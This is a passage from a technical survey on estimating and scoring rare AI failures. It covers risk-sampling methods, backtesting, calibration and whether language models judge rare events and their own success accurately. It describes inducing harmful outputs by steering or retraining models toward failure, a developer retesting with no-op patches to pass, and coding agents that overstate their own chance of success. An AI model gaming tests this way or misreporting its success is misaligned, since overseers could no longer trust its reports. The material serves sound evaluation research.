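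The estimate is right on average as long as every failure possible under p is also possible under q, but a single estimate can still be misleading. Suppose a second phrase is equally common in real inputs and also causes failures, but q includes it only once in a billion samples. The true failure probability is then two in a million. Nearly every batch of 1,000 samples misses the second phrase and gives an estimate of about one in a million, half the true value. About one batch in a million includes the phrase, and that batch's estimate is about 1. An evaluator with one batch will therefore almost certainly get the low estimate. If the evaluator scores reports against it, a reporter who understates the risk will almost always score better than an honest one.

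*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the benchmark on which Parulekar and Liu later tested their loss function. The task is to estimate how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular next word or word fragment, when the true probability is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and the evaluator can run the model only 65,536 times. Wu and Hilton's importance samplers, which search for inputs that make that output more likely, were the most accurate methods tested. But if the search finds no triggering input, the estimate is zero, which is worrying when the trigger might be well hidden.

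Wu and Hilton also tried a method that needs no example of the failure. It splits the model's final internal activations, the numbers from which it computes its output, into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs the first part of each sample with the second part of every sample, so n samples yield n² combinations. This assumes the two parts are independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu found that the method overestimates probabilities, most of all for the rarest events.

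Their own estimator uses multilevel splitting, which breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones. For an event with probability one in a million, an evaluator could set six thresholds on a measure of closeness to failure, spaced so that about a tenth of the samples that pass one threshold also pass the next. At each threshold, the evaluator discards the samples that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies at random. Estimating six probabilities of 0.1 takes far fewer samples than waiting for a one-in-a-million event to occur.

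Parulekar and Liu do this with internal activations instead of text, sampling the variations from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. They implicitly assume that this distribution is still accurate in the region where failures occur. Their estimates were less biased than those from the recombination method but more scattered, and they traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tail. The recombination method tends to overestimate, so it ranks first when the Shifted-Power Bregman loss penalizes underestimates heavily.

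### Rare responses to a fixed request

The benchmark varies the input and always takes the model's top choice. Deployed models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same request can get a safe answer a thousand times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The model's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

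Angell and colleagues estimate such probabilities with fewer samples by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse. They sample from this less safe version and reweight the results. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The method assumes that the altered model fails in the same ways as the original, and that the model judging the responses correctly identifies harm.

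Some of the estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to check with 10,000 ordinary samples. The estimates also depend heavily on how the request is worded. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording, but 19% with the most harmful of 25 paraphrases. An evaluator who scores a developer's report on one exact wording therefore learns little about how the model responds to the same request in practice.

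Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that building the less safe version this way requires examples of the failure, which are scarce when failures are rare. They instead retrain a copy of the model towards a related signal that is easier to measure. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the signal could be how likely the agent is to issue a delete command.

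Yang and colleagues tested this on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as 10⁻⁹. For one group of events rarer than 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training counted. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates for events that rare were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth. They also tried a sampler from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which makes small random changes to whole responses, but it found no instances of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

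These results are good, but the events were simple enough to verify. For a complicated failure, the related signal might miss one of the main ways the failure can happen, and the estimate would be too low for the same reason as in the two-phrase example. Yang and colleagues warn that a batch of samples can look stable even when it misses one of these ways.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure probability without altering the model. The method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to shift computation towards those that look risky. Suppose there are 100 partial responses, each with weight 0.01, and only one looks risky. The evaluator might continue 50 responses drawn from the other 99, each now with weight 0.0198, and 50 copies of the risky one, each with weight 0.0002.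 The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the finished responses that fail.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average no matter how the evaluator groups the responses, so it preserves the incentive for honest reports. The grouping affects only how much the estimates vary. If nothing in a half-finished response predicts the failure, copying it doesn't help, and most estimates will again be zero.

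All these sampling methods cause failures on purpose. That is harmless when the failure is only text on a researcher's screen, but Schwarzer and Niekum caution that inducing severe failures could be dangerous even during an evaluation. An agent with access to real systems would need to be tested on an isolated copy of them.

### Choosing which steps of a task to test

Most of these methods estimate a probability, but *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) estimates expected shortfall for multi-step tasks that the evaluator can restart from any step. (The paper measures returns, where low values are bad; this description uses losses.) Repeatedly running the whole task uses most of the sampling budget on steps that have little to do with large losses.

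In their method, the evaluator first runs a small pilot that samples every step equally often, then uses the results to model the whole task and compute the quantile v. With v fixed, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula multiplies any error in the expected excess over v by 1/(1 − a) to give the error in the expected shortfall. The evaluator can therefore calculate how much each sampled outcome at a given step would change the final estimate. Let σ be the standard deviation of that effect for one step, and w the share of the N remaining samples that the step receives. The variance of the estimate is roughly the sum of σ²/w over all steps, divided by N, and is smallest when each share is proportional to σ. For two steps with σ equal to 1 and 3, shares of 1/4 and 3/4 give a variance of 16/N, compared with 20/N for an even split.

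In CliffWalking, a small game in which an agent walks along the edge of a cliff, Tail-Influence Sampling had a mean squared error 76% lower than complete runs with the same budget and 41% lower than sampling steps in proportion to how often the agent visits them. When language models reviewed their own answers to exam questions, the pilot sometimes missed a rare but severe outcome and gave too little of the budget to the step that mattered. For two of six models, the method did worse than splitting the budget evenly across steps. Bourigault and colleagues then averaged the method's shares with shares based on visits, which brought the error for those two models below a tenth of the even split's. They prove that, with a large enough budget, this safer version has at most twice the error of the best possible allocation.

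The method helps least when failures are very rare. In the running example, the worst 5% of runs include every harmful run, so the 95% expected shortfall is 20 times the mean. The best way to allocate samples is then the same as for estimating the mean, which is easier to learn. Bourigault and colleagues saw this on questions about financial reports, where a version that targeted the mean had the lower error in 15 of 16 settings. Their theory also requires the quantile to stay the same when the probabilities change slightly. The running example violates this requirement at the 97% level, where the quantile isn't unique.

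Even so, on longer reviews of the financial questions with the model Phi-4-mini, the safer version's error was 29% to 64% of the error from complete runs. Restarting helps because the evaluator can join steps from different runs and so estimate the probability of a disastrous sequence that no single run contained. This works if what happens next depends only on the recorded state. In these experiments, the state was the current answer and the model's confidence in it, and the prompts left out everything earlier. An agent that remembers its earlier steps may act differently from one restarted at the same point. The evaluator would then have to include that memory in the state, and different runs would share far fewer steps.

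## Testing whether reported tail risks match outcomes

An evaluator with a record of risk reports and the losses that followed can check whether the reports matched the losses (calibration) and whether they were better than someone else's reports on the same runs. A reporter who always states the long-run average is perfectly calibrated but does badly in the comparison.

Suppose half of the tasks in the running example are routine and half are risky.

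| Tasks | Loss of 0 | Loss of 10 | Loss of 100 | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0 | 3 |
| Risky | 0.955 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 45 |
| All | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 24 |

The 95% quantile is 0 in every row. One reporter states a quantile of 0 and an expected shortfall of 24 before every task, which is correct for the tasks as a whole. A second reporter can tell the tasks apart and states an expected shortfall of 3 or 45, depending on the task. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide which tasks to give the agent. The joint score for the quantile and expected shortfall does distinguish them. Its logarithmic version gives the first reporter an expected penalty of 4.18 and the second 3.45.

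### Two conditions for a correct report

Tests of calibration rely on identification functions. An identification function takes a report and an outcome, and its expected value is zero only if the report is true. For the mean, it can be x − y. Expected shortfall has no identification function of its own, for much the same reason that it has no scoring function, but the pair of quantile v and expected shortfall e has two. In the form that Nolde and Ziegel give, they are

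1 − a − 1{y > v}

v + max(y − v, 0)/(1 − a) − e.

The first averages zero when losses exceed v in a fraction 1 − a of runs. The second averages zero when e equals the mean of Z, defined earlier as v + max(Y − v, 0)/(1 − a).

These functions are closely related to the scores. The slope of the logarithmic penalty with respect to e is (e − Z)/e², which is the second function multiplied by −1/e². Ziegel (2025), in *Point predictions and elicitability*, presents the general principle that the slope of the expected score is an expected identification function times a factor that depends only on the report. The expected score is lowest where its slope is zero, so an honest report also passes the test.

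An evaluator has to check both conditions. In the running example, a report of (10, 28) meets the second, because Z then averages 28, but fails the first, because losses exceed 10 on only 1% of runs instead of 5%. The first condition has to be loosened when many runs have exactly the same loss. The honest quantile in the example is 0, and losses exceed it on only 3% of runs, so the honest report would fail too. The evaluator should instead check that at most 5% of losses are above v and at least 5% are at or above it. The honest report passes this version, and (10, 28) still fails.

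A traditional backtest starts from the hypothesis that the reports are correct. The evaluator averages the identification functions over the record and rejects the hypothesis if the averages are further from zero than chance would explain. The long-standing Basel test uses only the first function. With a 99% quantile and 250 trading days, a bank's losses should exceed the reported quantile 2.5 times on average, and the bank stays in the green zone with up to four. A bank whose losses exceed the quantile twice as often as they should still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone.

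Acerbi and Szekely compared tests of expected shortfall with counting exceedances, using 250 observations, or about a year of daily data. One of their tests adds up the losses beyond the quantile and compares the total with what the reported expected shortfall implies, so it responds to both the number and the size of large losses. When heavy-tailed losses were 22% larger than the model assumed, this test detected the problem 52% of the time, compared with 37% for counting exceedances. When the model had the right variance but too thin a tail, the rates were only 9% and 7%. Another of their tests, which requires the whole forecast distribution, reached 31%, so all three methods usually missed a tail of the wrong shape.

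Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the reports are correct. Nolde and Ziegel also distinguish calibration on average from conditional calibration, which requires the identification functions to average zero given everything known before each run. The reporter who always states 24 is calibrated only on average. An evaluator who knows which tasks are risky can average the second function over those tasks alone and will get 45 − 24 = 21 instead of zero. An evaluator who doesn't know which tasks are risky can't detect the problem with this test.

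### Comparing a report with a benchmark

Fissler and colleagues propose comparing a bank's own model, the internal model, with a standard model that the regulator chooses. The evaluator scores both on the same outcomes with a strictly consistent scoring function and computes the Diebold–Mariano statistic, named after two economists who used it to compare forecasts:

T = (average penalty of the internal model − average penalty of the standard model) / standard error of the difference.

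A negative T favours the internal model. With enough data, T is roughly normal with variance 1, so if the two models are equally good, T falls below -1.645 by chance about 5% of the time and above 1.645 about as often.

The regulator can start from either of two null hypotheses. If the null is that the internal model is at least as good as the standard one, the bank passes unless T is above 1.645, so the regulator has to show that the model is worse. If the null is that the internal model is at most as good, the bank passes only if T is below −1.645, so the bank has to show that its model is better. Fissler and colleagues compare the second rule with clinical trials in which a new drug has to beat the existing treatment. Together, the rules define three zones. The bank passes under both rules below −1.645 (green) and fails under both above 1.645 (red). In between (yellow), it passes only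 if the regulator has the burden of proof.

They tested the idea in a simulation with 250 observations, repeated 10,000 times. Each day's return was normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean drawn that day from a standard normal distribution. An informed model used each day's mean, while an uninformed model used only the overall distribution of returns, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. In Scenario A, the bank used the informed model and the regulator used the uninformed one. In Scenario B, the two swapped models.

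| Test | Bank in green zone, Scenario A | Bank in green zone, Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional, 99% quantile | 89.35% | about 89% |
| Traditional, 97.5% expected shortfall | 93.62% | about 94% |
| Comparative, 99% quantile | 88.23% | about 0% |
| Comparative, 97.5% quantile and expected shortfall | 87.22% | about 0% |

In Scenario A, almost all the other results were yellow. Scenario B swaps the models, which only changes the sign of T, so the comparative tests put the bank in the red zone about 88% and 87% of the time. The traditional tests accept the uninformed model as often as the informed one because both are calibrated. Losses exceed the uninformed model's 99% quantile on 1% of days, as they should, and the test doesn't measure whether a forecaster could have known more.

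An evaluator of an AI agent could use the failure record from earlier runs as the standard model. In the example with routine and risky tasks, the two reporters' penalties differ by an average of 0.73 per run, with a standard deviation of about 6.3, so the evaluator would need roughly 470 runs for an 80% chance of putting the informed reporter in the green zone. A reporter can beat a poor benchmark and still be badly wrong, and the comparison's result can depend on the choice of score, so it makes sense to run both kinds of test.

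### Checking the record at any time

Agents in deployment continually produce new outcomes, and evaluators will want to look at the record before a planned end date. Ordinary tests don't allow this, because an evaluator who runs a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a much higher than 5% chance of eventually raising a false alarm.

Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025), in *E-backtesting*, offer a test that the evaluator can check or stop at any time. It works like a series of bets against the reporter. After each run, the evaluator computes an e-value:

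E = max(y − v, 0) / ((1 − a)(e − v)).

The expected value of E is (A(v) − v)/(e − v), where A(v) is the mean of Z. It equals 1 if both reported numbers are correct, and it is less than 1 if the reporter overstates e but gets v right. If e is too low, the expected value is more than 1 for any v below e, because A(v) is never lower than the true expected shortfall. So a reporter can't hide an understated expected shortfall by changing the reported quantile.

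The evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of it on each run, which multiplies the wealth by 1 − λ + λE. If the reports are adequate, the expected wealth never grows. Jean Ville's 1939 theorem then implies that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The chance of a false alarm at a wealth of 10 is therefore at most 10%, however often the evaluator looks. Wang and colleagues use thresholds of 2, 5 and 10 for minor, substantial and strong evidence. A threshold of 2 only limits the chance of a false alarm to 50%, so it suits an early warning but not a penalty.

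Evidence can build up slowly. When the reporter in the running example states (0, 12) but the truth is (0, 24), the best stake is about 0.8% of current wealth. Each harmless run reduces the wealth by 0.8%, a loss of 10 raises it by 13%, and a loss of 100 multiplies it by 2.4. The logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.003 per run on average, so the wealth takes roughly 800 runs to reach 10. This assumes that the evaluator knows the best stake. Wang and colleagues estimate it from past runs, so reaching 10 would usually take longer. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, study the same kind of error, in which the reported quantile is correct but the reported gap between it and the expected shortfall is too small. They derive approximate minimum sample sizes and compare them with simulations.

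Ruodu Wang, one of the method's developers, describes its performance on daily returns of the NASDAQ Composite index from 2005 to 2021. The method rejected forecasts based on normal distributions within months of the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Forecasts with heavier tails lasted longer, but evidence eventually built up against them too. The method never rejected a forecast set 10% above the best of the heavy-tailed ones.

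This shows how much the test favours caution. It detects only understated risk, and Wang and colleagues say that a similar test for overstated expected shortfall seems very hard to build. The test therefore works best alongside a score that penalizes overstatement. However, evidence can also build up against a report because its quantile is too cautious. The report (10, 24) has the right expected shortfall, but its expected e-value is 18/14, or about 1.29.

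A reporter might also overstate its risk for a while and understate it later, hoping the evaluator will have lost most of the wealth by then. One of Wang and colleagues' rules for choosing the stake limits this loss, because the evaluator bets nothing while past e-values average below 1. The evaluator would still be slow to start betting again, and could set the stake using only recent runs to shorten the delay.

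The methods in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* do not need a reported quantile. However, they require additional assumptions about how the losses arise, and evidence grows more slowly because the test has to allow for the missing quantile. An evaluator who can ask for the quantile seems to have little reason to do without it.

Comparative tests can also be run sequentially. In *Standard and comparative e-backtests for general risk measures*, Jiao, Wang and Zhao (2025) multiply the wealth after each run by 1 + λ × (the internal model's penalty − the standard model's penalty), so growing wealth is evidence that the internal model is worse. The evaluator has to choose λ small enough that the wealth can't become negative, which requires a limit on how far the penalties can differ. For severe AI failures, the evaluator may have to cap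 the losses to get that limit.

### Calibration within subgroups

Errors in different kinds of tasks can cancel out. The reporter who always states 24 understates the risk of risky tasks and overstates the risk of routine ones, so the total looks right. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires reports to be calibrated within each of many possibly overlapping groups of cases. For an AI agent, the groups might be tasks in which it can delete files, tasks in a particular language, or tasks that take more than an hour.

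Noarov and Roth (2023) proved in *The Scope of Multicalibration* that, under mild conditions, a continuous quantity can be multicalibrated if and only if it is elicitable. Calibration also depends on mixtures, because an evaluator checks it by pooling all the cases with the same report and comparing their outcomes with that report. If mixing distributions that share the same value of a quantity can change that value, even perfect reports can fail the check.

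This happens with the two deployment conditions used earlier, A and B. Each had a 90% expected shortfall of 10, but an equal mixture of the two had an expected shortfall of 12.5. An honest reporter who knows the condition would report 10 every time, but an evaluator who pools the runs would conclude that the reporter understated the risk.

Reporting the quantile as well solves the problem. The honest reports of (quantile, expected shortfall) are then (10, 10) under A and (0, 10) under B, so the evaluator puts them in different pools, and each pool has an expected shortfall of 10. Noarov and Roth prove that the two numbers can be multicalibrated together and give an algorithm for it. An evaluator who only wants to test the average can keep the runs in one pool if each run's Z is computed from that run's reported quantile. Z is then always 10 under A and averages 10 under B.

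Splitting the data into many groups leaves few failures in each. If failures happen once in 1,000 runs, a group that makes up 5% of 20,000 runs will contain one failure on average. An evaluator who tests twenty groups at the 5% significance level should also expect about one false alarm even if every report is right. It is better to choose a few groups in advance, based on where failures would matter most.

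### Calibration above a threshold

When a reporter states a whole distribution, the usual check is to find where each outcome fell within it. If the distributions are right and losses vary continuously, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of their stated distributions, a tenth in the next, and so on. This check can miss errors in the tail, because few outcomes fall there and errors in different forecasts can cancel.

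Tail calibration concentrates on losses above a threshold t and has two parts. The first is occurrence: among runs with a stated 3% chance of exceeding t, 3% should exceed it. The second is severity, which concerns only the runs that exceeded t. The evaluator computes where each loss fell within the part of its stated distribution above t:

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

These values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose a report implies that half of all losses above 5 will be above 20. If 80% of the observed losses above 5 are above 20, the report understates severity even if it gets the number of failures right.

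*Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) uses this division to correct reports without retraining the model that produced them. Its method, PostTail, learns two corrections from past forecasts and outcomes. One converts stated probabilities of exceeding t into probabilities that match observed frequencies. The other reshapes the distribution above t so that past exceedances would have been evenly spread. PostTail combines the two and leaves the relative probabilities of losses below t unchanged.

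They tested PostTail on eight standard datasets, with t at the 90th percentile of the training outcomes. For models trained in the ordinary way, PostTail reduced their measure of tail miscalibration, an average gap between observed and ideal frequencies, from 17.4 to 13.6 percentage points. A method that recalibrates the whole distribution reduced it only to 16.5, and PostTail had the lower error in 80 of 120 comparisons between the two. For models already trained with a penalty for tail miscalibration, PostTail reduced the error from 15.0 to 13.4 but slightly worsened the continuous ranked probability score. The improvements were modest, and most of the original error remained.

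Exceedances were also fairly common, at about one outcome in ten. In simulations with very few exceedances, the corrections could make calibration worse unless Shahroudi and Kull shrank them towards no change. With no exceedances, PostTail leaves the forecasts unchanged. For the severity correction, a standard bound puts the curve estimated from m exceedances within √(1.84/m) of the true curve everywhere, with 95% confidence. This margin is 0.30 for 20 exceedances and 0.14 for 100. An agent that exceeds the threshold once in 1,000 runs would need about 100,000 runs to produce 100 exceedances.

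### How many runs without a failure are enough?

Often the record contains no failures at all. Suppose a developer claims that an agent fails at most once in 1,000 runs. If the true failure probability is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent claims a failure probability below 0.001, a record of n runs with no failures supports that claim with 95% confidence when an agent with a failure probability of 0.001 or more would have at most a 5% chance of producing the same record. This requires n to be at least log 0.05 / log 0.999, or 2,995 runs. Dividing 3 by the claimed rate gives approximately the number of runs needed.

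| Claimed rate | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | about 474,000 |

A short record with no failures may be consistent with a low reported risk without supporting it. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure, but an agent that fails once in 100 runs still has a 37% chance.

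The test can also reject an agent that meets its claim. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs on average, exactly the claimed rate, has only a 5% chance of completing all 2,995 runs without a failure. Even an agent that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 26% chance of at least one failure. To be fairly sure of passing, a developer needs an agent much safer than the claim, or a longer test that allows a few failures.

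These figures also assume that the test runs resemble deployment and that the evaluator notices every failure. If a judge misses half of the failures, the evaluator needs about twice as many runs. Repeated attempts at the same few tasks provide less evidence than the same number of separate tasks. If a developer responds to each failed test with a patch that does nothing and then retests, a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 40% chance of completing at least one of ten 2,995-run tests without a failure. The evaluator therefore needs to see the failed tests as well.

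A clean record doesn't show how bad a failure would be, so the evaluator has to assume a maximum loss to convert a failure rate into an expected shortfall. If no loss can exceed 10,000 and at most one run in 1,000 causes any harm, the 95% expected shortfall is at most 0.001 × 10,000/0.05 = 200. So 2,995 clean runs support a bound of 200, and lowering the bound to 2 would take about 300,000 clean runs.

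## How well calibrated language models are about rare events and their own failures

A proper score gives a model a reason to state what it believes, but the belief may still be inaccurate. In recent tests, language models overestimated the chance of rare events in simulated worlds and underestimated their own chance of failing. This difference is partly due to how researchers chose the questions.

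### Rare events in simulated worlds

Real events rarely provide enough outcomes to check a forecast of 1%. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoided this problem by using simulations. They ran a simulation to a chosen point, gave 24 language models a text report on its state and asked what would happen next. They then replayed the simulation from that point 1,000 times with different random seeds. The share of replays in which an event happens is close to its true probability, with a typical error of about 0.4 percentage points when that probability is 1.5%. This let them compute each forecast's excess score almost exactly.

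One simulation was Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, which ran without a player and produced occasional disasters such as plane crashes. Of the 3,000 yes-or-no questions, 940 had a true probability above zero but no higher than 5%. These probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. All 24 models overestimated, although the more capable ones overestimated less. A constant forecast of 5% scored better than every model, with an excess logarithmic score of 0.035 bits, compared with 0.048 for the best model, GPT-5.5.

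The results were similar in Freeciv, a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilizations compete. On 300 rare-event questions, the true probabilities averaged 2%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. Forecasting 5% for every question again scored better than every model.

In Freeciv, the models were also bad at telling likely events from unlikely ones. On 750 questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, their forecasts averaged 26% for the least likely events (true probability about 9%) and 38% for the most likely (about 91%). On 50 other questions about near-certain events, every model did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. A model that gives almost everything a probability of about 30% will overstate rare events even if it has no particular tendency to exaggerate danger.

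Some of this error was unavoidable because the models saw only a text report, while the replays started from the full state of the simulation. Lee and colleagues also requested the lowest reasoning setting that each model offered. The Micropolis prompt named the Brier score, under which stating 5% for an event with a probability of 1.5% adds only 0.0012 to the expected penalty.

### Why a constant 5% is hard to beat

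Lee and colleagues selected the rare-event questions by their true probability, which the models did not know. This kind of selection can make even an ideal forecaster appear to exaggerate.

Suppose ten questions look the same to a forecaster, but nine have a true probability of 1% and one has a true probability of 60%. The forecaster should give the average, 6.9%, for all ten. If the evaluator then keeps only the questions with a true probability of at most 5%, the forecast is almost seven times too high on the nine that remain. Its excess score on those nine is 0.060 bits, worse than the 0.036 bits for a constant forecast of 5%. Over all ten questions, the 6.9% forecast does better, at 0.192 bits against 0.197. The constant does better on the nine because whoever chose it knew that the tenth question had been removed.

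Lee and colleagues point out this advantage and also use a fairer comparison, the base rate, which is the average true probability of the same question in the other cities or games. On the rare-event questions, 16 of the 24 models beat the base rate in Micropolis and nine did in Freeciv. On these questions in Freeciv, the base rate averaged 17%, the models' forecasts averaged 21%, and the true probability averaged 2%. So most of the apparent exaggeration in Freeciv would also appear in a forecaster that relied only on past frequencies.

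As with scoring only disasters, an evaluator can avoid the problem by sorting questions by the stated probability. This can reverse the finding. On the 750 Freeciv questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, forecasts below 10% averaged 4.9%, but the events' true probabilities averaged 43.6%. That comparison is distorted in the other direction, because Lee and colleagues had already removed the truly rare events.

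### How the question was asked

The overestimate was also smaller when each prompt contained more questions. Lee and colleagues gave eight of the models the same Micropolis questions in batches of different sizes. The average forecast for rare events was 15.1 percentage points too high with one question per prompt, 9.6 points too high with four, and 7.2 points too high with fifty.

The example answers in the prompt, 0.65 and 0.03, may explain some of this. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 to 24.5% of questions asked one at a time, but to only 1.9% of questions asked in pairs. Leaving out every answer of 0.65 reduced the difference between single questions and pairs but did not eliminate it.

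In Freeciv, grouping the questions cut the excess score on rare events from 0.556 to 0.332 bits but made forecasts of near-certain events worse. Grouping seems to have lowered forecasts in general. On 231 mid-range questions that appeared in both runs, the average forecast fell from 42% to 33%, while the true average was 49%. However, the runs also took place on different dates, and two models had moved to different hosts. An evaluator comparing reported risks should therefore ask every model in the same format, because a model that reports 5% in a group of questions might have reported 10% if asked that question alone.

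### Upper quantiles that were too low

Lee and colleagues also asked the models how large some quantities would become, such as the number of cities a civilization would capture. Here the models made the opposite error and forecast values that were too low. In Freeciv, at 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' stated 75th percentile 55.8% of the time on average, whereas well-calibrated forecasts would be exceeded at most 25% of the time. Most of these quantities grew strongly after the report ended, and the models apparently allowed for too little growth.

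The same thing happened with real data. Lee and colleagues asked 28 models to forecast measles cases in US states, using records of 1,339 seasons that began between 1928 and 1962. In forecasts made 20 weeks ahead, cases exceeded the stated 75th percentile 82.3% of the time on average, and every model's rate was above the 25% expected from calibrated forecasts.

In Freeciv, the same models stated probabilities that were too high for rare events and upper quantiles that were too low. The low quantiles are the more worrying error for a risk report, even though the 75th percentile is far from the extreme tail. An evaluator who scaled down every reported number to correct the probabilities would make the quantile error worse.

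### Forecasts of real events

On prediction-market questions, there is little evidence that models overstate unlikely events. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,367 real events, about three quarters of them in sport, using a benchmark called Prophet Arena. The five models it highlights had binned calibration errors of 0.041 to 0.067, compared with 0.069 for the market prices. The models saw recent news and those prices, so they could start from the crowd's estimate. OpenAI's o3, the best calibrated model, was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%.

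Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models without such help on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions that closed on the Kalshi prediction market after 1 October 2025. Calibration errors ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2.

The figure for GPT-5.2 is probably an artefact. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one probability below 50%, so it was apparently stating its confidence in whichever answer it chose. A confident "no" therefore counted as a confident "yes". The results for DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi also look partly affected.

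Claude's answers fit the intended format, and they understated the probability of unlikely events. Claude gave 36 events a probability below 10%, with an average of 5.4%. At that average, about two of the events should have happened, but seven did. This is a small sample from one model, but Nel grouped the forecasts by stated probability, so the selection problem in the simulated worlds doesn't apply.

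### Agents' estimates of their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to predict their own success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems. One agent wrote a patch, and another agent built on the same model estimated the probability that the first would succeed. The second agent could read files but couldn't run the tests. It saw only the task and the code in some experiments, and a partial record of the work or the finished patch in others. In one version of the experiment with the finished patch, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs before estimating.

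| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After, told to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

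After an ordinary review, Gemini put its chance of failure at 23%, but it failed 78% of the time. The only estimate that wasn't overconfident was Claude's at three quarters of the way through, which was underconfident by ten points.

As tasks progressed, confidence fell about as much on those that succeeded as on those that failed. Average confidence in the two groups differed by less than five points at every checkpoint. An evaluator who stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore stop successful and failing runs almost equally often.

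Asking the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates of success by 12 to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by nearly the same amount on good patches (11 points) as on bad ones (12), so the instruction made it more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on bad patches and 5 on good ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. These two models may have found real faults, but with only 100 tasks, neither difference was statistically significant.

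Using each model's overall success rate as the estimate for every task would give Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores from the agents' own estimates, made before or after the task, were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. The agents did not know their success rates, but a developer with a record of past runs would, and could get better scores by using those rates instead of the agents' estimates.

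In a smaller test with 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT and Gemini were overconfident about both their own patches and each other's, so a bias towards a model's own work doesn't explain the results. GPT's confidence averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's.

### Estimating another agent's success rate

Models did much better when they could see other agents' results. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, read a summary of each other's reasoning and then revise. They tested accuracy using only the first round, in which five copies of a model, each with a different expert persona, estimated an agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark after seeing the other agents' results.

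Across three benchmarks, estimates by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. The models' advantage came mostly from information about which agents they were judging. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true rates fell from above 0.9 to −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another. Uninformed guesses near the average of the other agents would also produce a negative correlation, because leaving out a strong agent lowers that average.

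The stated uncertainty was less reliable. Each panellist also gave a range of plausible values, which contained the true rate in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. On one benchmark, the largest error was for an agent that outperformed every agent the panel had seen. That is a problem for safety evaluations, which often assess a system more capable than its predecessors.

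### Whether post-training damages calibration

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant through post-training, which rewards responses that people prefer or that a program can verify. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which rewarding a model only for correct answers worsened its calibration, and evidence that training on human preferences skews the probabilities a model gives to its next words.

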